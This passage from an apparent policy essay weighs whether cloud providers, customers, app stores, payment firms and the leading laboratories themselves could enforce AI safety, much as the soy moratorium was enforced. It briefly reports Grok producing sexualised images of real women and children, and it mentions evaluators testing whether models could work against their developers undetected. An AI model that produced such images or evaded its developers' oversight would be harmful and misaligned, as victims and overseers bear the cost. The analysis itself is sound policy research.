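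| xAI | Its own Colossus data centres | Part of SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Part of Google |
| Meta | Its own data centres; since late 2025 also Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Part of Meta |

Epoch AI cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic do not rent all the capacity of the clouds they use. But some of their supply is concentrated in a few places. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had computing power equivalent to a million or more H100 chips, and about 500,000 chips' worth was on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Amazon could have cut off up to half of Anthropic's computing power by denying it access to that campus.

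Anthropic has since spread its business more widely among providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different providers. This makes a cut-off by one provider easier to survive, but Anthropic warns in its filing that moving work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming", according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

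### What the providers would lose

Anthropic has promised to pay three of its providers minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts and the yearly averages. The last column compares each average with four times the provider's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Provider | Minimum payment | Period | Yearly average | Share of cloud revenue |
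|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 13 percent |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 6 percent |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 5 percent |

A provider could survive losing 5 or 6 percent of its cloud revenue, and while chips are scarce it could rent the freed capacity to another customer. Its shares in the laboratory would be harder to replace. After Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7 percent of its stock and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $147 billion. If Amazon cut Anthropic off and the share price halved, Amazon would lose about $80 billion, equal to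 seven years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

Estimates from before the listing were much lower, at roughly 9 percent for Amazon and at least 6.6 percent for Google. They excluded notes that Amazon could convert into shares, which may explain part of the difference. Amazon had also agreed to a 12 percent ceiling, which it could waive.

These stakes do not give the providers control of the laboratory. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon therefore cannot vote for a safer policy. It could threaten to withhold computing power or money, but withholding either would reduce the value of its own investment.

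Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It held about 27 percent of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share and may have brought in other cloud providers as shareholders.

Suppliers also finance Anthropic in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the chip supplier Broadcom agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic issues notes during what the contract calls a breach period. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic brings computing capacity into use, and Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. These loans reward Anthropic for growing, whereas soy traders could deny credit to farms that cleared forest.

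Cloud providers also sell access to AI companies' models. Customers can buy access to Anthropic's models through an existing cloud account, and the provider keeps a fee. Hindustan Times reports that such sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A provider could therefore stop selling a model it considered unsafe while still supplying the developer with computing power. Both companies would lose less than in a complete cut-off, but business customers could still buy the model from Anthropic directly or through a rival cloud provider.

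A joint refusal would raise a further competition-law problem that the soy traders did not face. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer their own models, so a boycott of Anthropic would remove a competitor. Anthropic says in its filing that its ties to the three companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny.

### Laboratories with their own data centres

No cloud provider can cut off xAI's main supply of computing power, which comes from its own two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee. The sites had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, and xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 alone to about 1.4 million. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are similarly protected, because their parent companies would have to cut off their own laboratories.

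A refusal that reached only OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore help the other three, especially Google, which could give the freed chips to DeepMind.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land and electricity and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that the company expects the programme to provide a growing share of its computing power. The three large clouds account for only about 31 percent of the $895 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing and infrastructure by early November 2026. Anthropic would still need landlords, power companies and Broadcom, but none of them sells competing models.

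### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, is the main early argument for regulating AI through cloud providers. It proposes that providers could secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against those who break them. Much of this would use information that providers already hold to run data centres and bill customers.

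A cloud provider can first check a customer's identity by asking for company documents, comparing the name on the account with the source of payment, and looking for owners hidden behind an intermediary. Palm oil refiners have the same difficulty identifying who owns shadow companies. Resellers make identification harder, because the provider may know the reseller but not its customers.

The second is an estimate of how much computation a customer has used. This is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the time they ran and the fraction of their capacity in use. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a customer runs 50,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity, the total is

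50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most AI models, so this run would have exceeded it. The provider knows from its billing records how many chips ran and for how long, and it can estimate from their power use how heavily they were used.

The provider also needs to distinguish training a model from its everyday use. Training one large model usually keeps thousands of linked chips exchanging data at a steady rate for weeks. Answering users' questions takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. Telling the two apart is getting harder because laboratories now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

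A provider can tell that a customer is training a very large model without reading the customer's data. But cloud records show only the size of the training, not whether the model can help someone build a weapon or what safeguards the laboratory has, so a provider that wanted to refuse unsafe training would need test results from the laboratory or an outside evaluator. If a customer spreads its work over several clouds, each provider sees only part of it.

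Monitoring also gives the provider commercial information about a competitor. Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers may learn about its computing needs and use this information in their own strategies. An independent body could hold the records instead, as with the soy traders' list.

### The American rule on foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made some of these checks compulsory. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The identity requirement came from a January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement from the 2023 order.

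President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The 2021 order remained in place, so the identity checks could still have gone ahead, but their status since then needs verifying. The November 2026 export rule on overseas data centres deals with part of the same problem.

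Even if the rule had been finished, it would have had little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, because it concerned foreign customers whom cloud providers might not know. Both companies are leading American laboratories that the providers know very well.

### Ending service

The contracts make it hard for Anthropic to leave. It can cancel its agreement with Amazon only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and its agreement with Microsoft only for a breach or for undelivered capacity. These clauses do not specify when a provider may stop serving Anthropic. If Amazon stopped without a contractual right to do so, that might count as a breach and release Anthropic from the rest of its $110 billion commitment.

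SpaceX negotiated much more freedom to end its agreement with Anthropic. In May 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Musk later described the Colossus 1 agreement as a 180-day lease followed by the 90-day right to cancel, and said SpaceX might need the capacity back if supply became very tight (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

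Musk also wrote that his company could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) noted that the press release did not mention this condition and that nobody had confirmed whether the contract did. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

With a 90-day exit, SpaceX would not need to prove harm. It could give notice because it wanted the chips for its own Grok models, and outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a commercial one. The threat is also limited because Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, would make up less than a quarter of Anthropic's supply if added to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The two companies have since signed further deals, bringing the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

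### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit after press reports and a campaign by employees. On 6 August, The Guardian, with the magazines +972 and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. This account still needs checking against the original reports.

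Microsoft had said in May that it found no evidence its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it ordered a new review by outside lawyers. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees that had been protesting for more than a year, occupied part of the company's headquarters campus and then the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of those involved.

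On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. It had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects providers to use roughly this kind of evidence.

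The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the report is right, the refusal caused the unit some trouble but probably did not stop the surveillance. Microsoft acted alone and had about a fifth of the cloud market, and the data could be moved to another provider.

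The case shows that people who have no power over a soy trader can put pressure on a cloud provider. Microsoft competes for skilled engineers, some of whom can see what its customers buy, and the public knows its brand. Employees had protested for months, but the company acted only after journalists supplied specific evidence, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved by themselves.

Microsoft could also present its decision to disable a few of Unit 8200's services as enforcement of an existing contract, because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It had no shares in Unit 8200, did not compete with it, and could keep most of its business with the Israeli government.

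Campaigners who wanted a provider to cut off a frontier laboratory would have none of these advantages. They would first need a rule that defined unsafe training, and then evidence that the laboratory had broken it. They would also be asking the provider to damage an investment worth far more than the services Microsoft withdrew. Asking the provider only to refuse extra capacity for a particular training run, while still serving the laboratory's existing users, might have a better chance. Even then, the laboratory could try to do the training on another provider's chips.

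## Large customers, app stores and payment companies

McDonald's and large European food retailers could press the soy traders in 2006 because the traders needed their business. Large buyers of AI services might press AI firms in the same way. App stores and payment companies are more like the traders, since they stand between many software makers and many users. Large buyers, app stores and payment companies can all push an AI firm to change a product or a content rule, but they have much less influence over how it trains new models. The largest buyer to press an AI firm so far, the US Department of Defense, wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

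### Who pays the laboratories

OpenAI has too many customers for a campaign to reach them through just a few. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* cites 1.2 billion weekly users, and in August OpenAI (2026) said more than two million businesses used its products. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Business customers are becoming more important, however. In October 2024, consumer subscriptions made up about 75 percent of OpenAI's business, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview reported by Gulf News. Consumers still brought in 60 percent of revenue at the start of 2026, but businesses were bringing in more than consumers by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish what its largest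 customers spend.

If consumers provide half of OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue, each paying customer brings in about $17 a month. About 20 million subscribers would therefore have to cancel for a boycott to cut the company's revenue by a tenth.

Anthropic depends more on large customers. The table combines the PYMNTS figures with figures from two Financial Express articles, *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and the later *Anthropic IPO*, and from an analysis by the investor-research site Sacra.

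| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Larger customers | About half of revenue from businesses of all sizes | 74 percent of revenue from 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year |
| Smaller customers | About 100 million paying ChatGPT customers | About 40 million, providing 26 percent of revenue |
| Five largest customers | Not published | About 25 percent of revenue |

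Anthropic has not named its largest customers. Two of them each accounted for 12 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. No customer exceeded 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026. In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot were Anthropic's biggest customers, so some of the largest buyers may in effect be resellers.

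Five customers with a quarter of Anthropic's revenue could seriously damage the company if they left together. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $4.2 billion in revenue a quarter. If its costs stayed the same, its operating loss could rise from the third quarter's $567 million to $4.8 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of its customers can leave at any time. Much of its spending on computing power is fixed by contract, but while computing power is scarce, Anthropic could probably sell some of the freed capacity to other customers.

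The customers would also need an alternative to buy. In 2006, food companies could demand soy from old fields because it was plentiful and cost about the same. If every leading laboratory broke a proposed safety rule, a company that refused to buy from offenders would have to give up the best models. Customers would have much more influence if at least one leading laboratory already followed the rule.

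### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million.

In September 2025, the Defense Department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept the department's terms, and it refused.

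President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and they also supply Anthropic with computing power and handle nearly half of its sales. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have extended one customer's boycott to the companies Anthropic depends on most.

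In March, the Department of War formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws. In court, the Justice Department read the order much more narrowly, saying that military contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That reading removed most of the threat to Anthropic's suppliers and commercial sales.

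Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company might stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove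 Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not bar it from the rest of the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign suppliers to cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

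Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, but no court has tested that estimate. Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The Pentagon contract itself was worth little more than one day of third-quarter revenue.

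The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Claude at first. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or supply-chain activities. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept, so the sides still disagree about what the dispute was over.

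Both sides had alternatives. Anthropic had thousands of commercial customers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks within hours of the February deadline. That agreement drew more people into QuitGPT, a consumer boycott that had begun weeks earlier over other complaints, including a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund. Within days, OpenAI tightened the agreement's wording on domestic surveillance. The boycott may have had little to do with that change, because employees and journalists had also objected.

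The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembles Mato Grosso's campaign against the soy pact. In both, a government objected to companies holding themselves to a stricter standard than the law required and used public money to penalise them. Mato Grosso won because its tax breaks were worth far more to the traders than the pact was. The Pentagon had much less to withhold, and by late November Anthropic had not given up its two restrictions.

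### OpenAI and Cursor

A laboratory can also refuse a customer. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models. The announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Whether OpenAI kept to that date still needs confirming.

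Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. In each case, a laboratory cut supply to a product once a rival owned it or seemed likely to buy it.

These products depend on the laboratories more than the laboratories depend on them. In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, cited by ITPro, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for connecting different software, and executives may overestimate the disruption. But the result suggests that many large customers would struggle to carry out a threat to leave.

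Cursor could cope with losing OpenAI's models better than most because it already offers models from other laboratories, so its users could go on working. A customer that OpenAI refused on safety grounds could also switch to another laboratory's models.

### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models. Many of these are small files that adapt an open-weight model to produce images in a particular style or of a particular person. Some users made files that reproduce the likeness of real women and used them to create pornography without the women's consent. The following account and the account of Grok below still need checking against the original reports.

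The pressure came from payment companies. A website that takes cards usually signs a contract with a processor rather than with Visa or Mastercard directly. The processor has to follow the card networks' rules and can be fined if its clients break them, so it has reason to drop a small, risky website. The website may then struggle to find another processor, because Mastercard keeps a list of businesses that processors have dropped, and other processors check it before accepting a new client. This list serves some of the same purpose as the soy traders' shared list of barred farms.

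In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual and violent content, citing its payment partners' requirements. Its card processor still dropped it in May. Civitai said the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated adult content, even where it was legal. Later that month, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, which it said was a condition for talks with new payment partners. It also cited new legislation. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act in May, making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The timing and Civitai's own statement suggest that payments were the immediate reason for the ban.

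Civitai users could still pay in other ways, including cryptocurrency. In July, the technology news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models of real people had reappeared on Hugging Face, the main host of open-weight models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had earlier counted almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes of real people, most of them on Civitai, so the copies on Hugging Face equalled about a seventh of that total. Nobody can count the copies that users had already saved on their own computers.

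The ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find, which matters when the harm depends on how many people make the images. But Civitai did not train the large models its users adapted. Even if it had closed, people could still have run those models on their own hardware.

### Grok and the app stores

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

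On 9 January 2026, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the problem. A coalition of women's, child-safety and technology groups made the same demand the following week. Apple and Google together control the app stores on nearly every smartphone outside China, so a joint refusal would have covered a very large share of the mobile app market. Both companies had rules against this kind of content.

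Neither company removed the apps. Apple could still have put pressure on xAI privately, for instance by holding up an update. It acted more openly against smaller developers. Later that month, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, identified dozens of apps in the two stores that could make people in photographs appear undressed, and Apple removed more than two dozen of them.

Removing X would have carried much greater risks. It is a large social network whose owner has powerful political allies. X and xAI were already suing Apple, claiming that it favoured ChatGPT in the App Store, and banning Grok would have given them another example to cite in court. Google faced a further difficulty because its own Gemini competes with Grok.

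On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app and website could still produce such images.

There is little reason to credit the campaign against the app stores for these changes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general had announced one too. Any of these could have put more pressure on X than a request that Apple and Google had not granted.

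Removing the apps would have made Grok less convenient, but people could still have reached both it and X through a web browser, and existing users could probably have kept the apps. App stores are a stronger chokepoint for products that need access to a phone's camera or notifications than for a chatbot that works on a web page.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face offered a way around Civitai's ban for some models, but it is also a possible chokepoint because developers around the world use it to publish and download open-weight models. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to an article that month in The Next Web.

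The host can remove a model, require its publisher to add a warning, or make users identify themselves before they download it. Any of these would reduce casual use. The host's influence is strongest before publication, when it could ask for safety tests. Once people have downloaded a model, removing the page doesn't affect their copies, and they can upload them elsewhere. ModelScope, a similar service run by the Chinese company Alibaba, already hosts many of the same models. Developers can also put the files on their own websites.

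Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site busy, because people who run open-weight models need hardware and Nvidia sells most of it. The purchase price equals about eleven days of its data-centre revenue, so it can easily afford to run the site at a loss. Given this motive, Nvidia might still remove illegal content to protect its reputation, but it would probably not hold back powerful open models as a precaution.

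Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face also gives governments and campaigners one large company to press about both chips and open models. Nvidia has far more to lose from a political dispute than Hugging Face had on its own. Governments already control where Nvidia may sell its chips, and they could use that power to demand changes at Hugging Face.

### Why the pressure rarely reaches training

App stores and card companies become involved only after a laboratory has trained a model and has something to sell. The laboratory gets the computing power, data and skilled staff it needs for training through other companies and contracts. A cloud provider can stop a training run by switching off the chips, but an app store can only make the finished model harder to sell.

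OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in October 2026 that the company was holding back a next-generation model for more safety work while its spending on computing power for frontier research continued to rise, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research, and customers and app stores have no say in that use.

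Investors also protect training from a sudden loss of sales. OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and a $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. A boycott that cut revenue by a tenth would have removed about 5 percent of the money it spent that quarter. The indirect effect could be larger, because investors are paying for future sales and might stop if they thought customers were leaving for good. Even then, OpenAI would probably spend less overall, and it might cut safety research before it cut training.

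Card companies and app stores also handle only part of an AI lab's income. Large businesses can pay by bank transfer or through an existing cloud account. Open-weight models can spread without any payment.

Buyers can ask how a model was trained. McDonald's did not own soy farms, but it could demand soy that wasn't grown on recently cleared land. A bank could likewise refuse to buy a model unless an outside evaluator had examined the training process and the unreleased versions. An app store could require the same of every chatbot. It is harder to set a standard that someone can check and to find enough buyers who will insist on it. Soy buyers could use satellite images to check for clearing, but an AI customer would depend on the laboratory to give the evaluator access.

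## The leading AI laboratories as signatories

Soy campaigners needed the traders because there were far too many farms to sign up one by one. The most capable AI models are trained by so few companies that each can sign a pledge directly. Five American companies lead the field: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, all five signed a White House accord on safety.

A small group is easier to organise, as Olson argued, and its members can watch one another. But a laboratory may have to give up more than a soy trader did. The traders refused to buy a small part of what farmers grew, and they could buy the same beans elsewhere. A laboratory that agreed to limit its models would restrict its own main product, much like a farmer who promises not to clear forest.

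### How much the five companies cover

There is no agreed test of which companies count as frontier laboratories. Anthropic has proposed one in a policy framework, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. A company would count if it trains very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. OpenAI earns $500 million in less than a week. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models and might meet the test, which would bring the number of American companies to seven.

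The five companies' share of frontier models depends on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count. They probably make nearly all of the very best models. If models a few months behind also count, frontier developers include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and the five may be only about half of those developers.

By the Epoch AI estimates used earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind together used at most about 40 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Adding all of Meta's chips would bring the total to a little over half, though Meta also uses them for advertising and social media. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total. Cloud providers owned much of the rest, and a new laboratory with enough money could rent from them.

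### The White House accord

Executives from the five companies and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as writing that "the leaders of every major American lab" had made the commitment. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European company.

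Each signatory promised four layers of control. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

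The accord sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast a company may train the next one. The auditor checks whether the company's own controls work as intended, so a laboratory could pass while training a model that its critics think nobody should build. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In this respect the accord is closer to the traders' separate promises in the Cerrado than to the Amazon pact, in which every signatory used the same list.

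The accord also creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Still, a company that openly ignored it would risk annoying an administration that controls export licences and federal contracts.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the six companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance by the same date. It is therefore too early to say whether the six will keep their commitments.

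### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than an audit. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow development of the most capable models until safety research catches up. The first step he proposed was to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

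The two companies have carried out the promise differently. Anthropic gave this level of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, using NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

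| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Four set claims about whether models could work against their developers undetected |
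| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell the company before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI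 replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits matter because an evaluator who sees only what the company selects can miss the same problems the company missed. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks. It may find many problems there and still learn little about the next run. But because METR is working inside both companies, it could notice if one follows much weaker practices than the other.

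The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's other partners include Accenture, a consulting firm. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that the two companies will each spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. Accenture will find it hard to appear independent of Anthropic with a joint investment of that size. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to contract research than to an audit.

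The evaluators' main power is to publish what they find. Even with full access, they could not promise that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings that researchers have not tested.

### Developers about four months behind

Edwards and Emberson estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, none of which has signed the accord. The lag gives a rough idea of how long the signatories could slow down before others caught up.

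Let *L* be the lag in months, and suppose that the signatories slow to a fraction *r* of their present speed while outsiders carry on as before. The outsiders draw level after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

If the signatories stop completely, non-signatories catch up in four months. If the signatories continue at half speed, it takes eight months, and at three-quarters speed, sixteen. The signatories would therefore stay ahead after a short delay to finish safety tests, but would lose their lead in a lasting slowdown.

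The outsiders would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from replicating their models. If the leaders released nothing new, the outsiders would have less to copy. Chinese developers also have far fewer chips, and matching an existing model may be easier than going beyond it. The true gap may already be wider than four months, since laboratories use some models internally before releasing them and never release others.

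However, the lag in a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, can be smaller than the average lag. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies by signing a pledge later.

A lead of a few months can be useful if the companies use it for defence. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to its model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. If the organisations fix the flaws before an open-weight model can find them, that model does less damage.

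### Why the coverage formula fits badly

The opening section's formula assumes that non-signatories can serve only a limited share of the market. That assumption fails for open-weight models, so a single non-signatory that releases one with a dangerous capability could supply every customer the signatories refuse.

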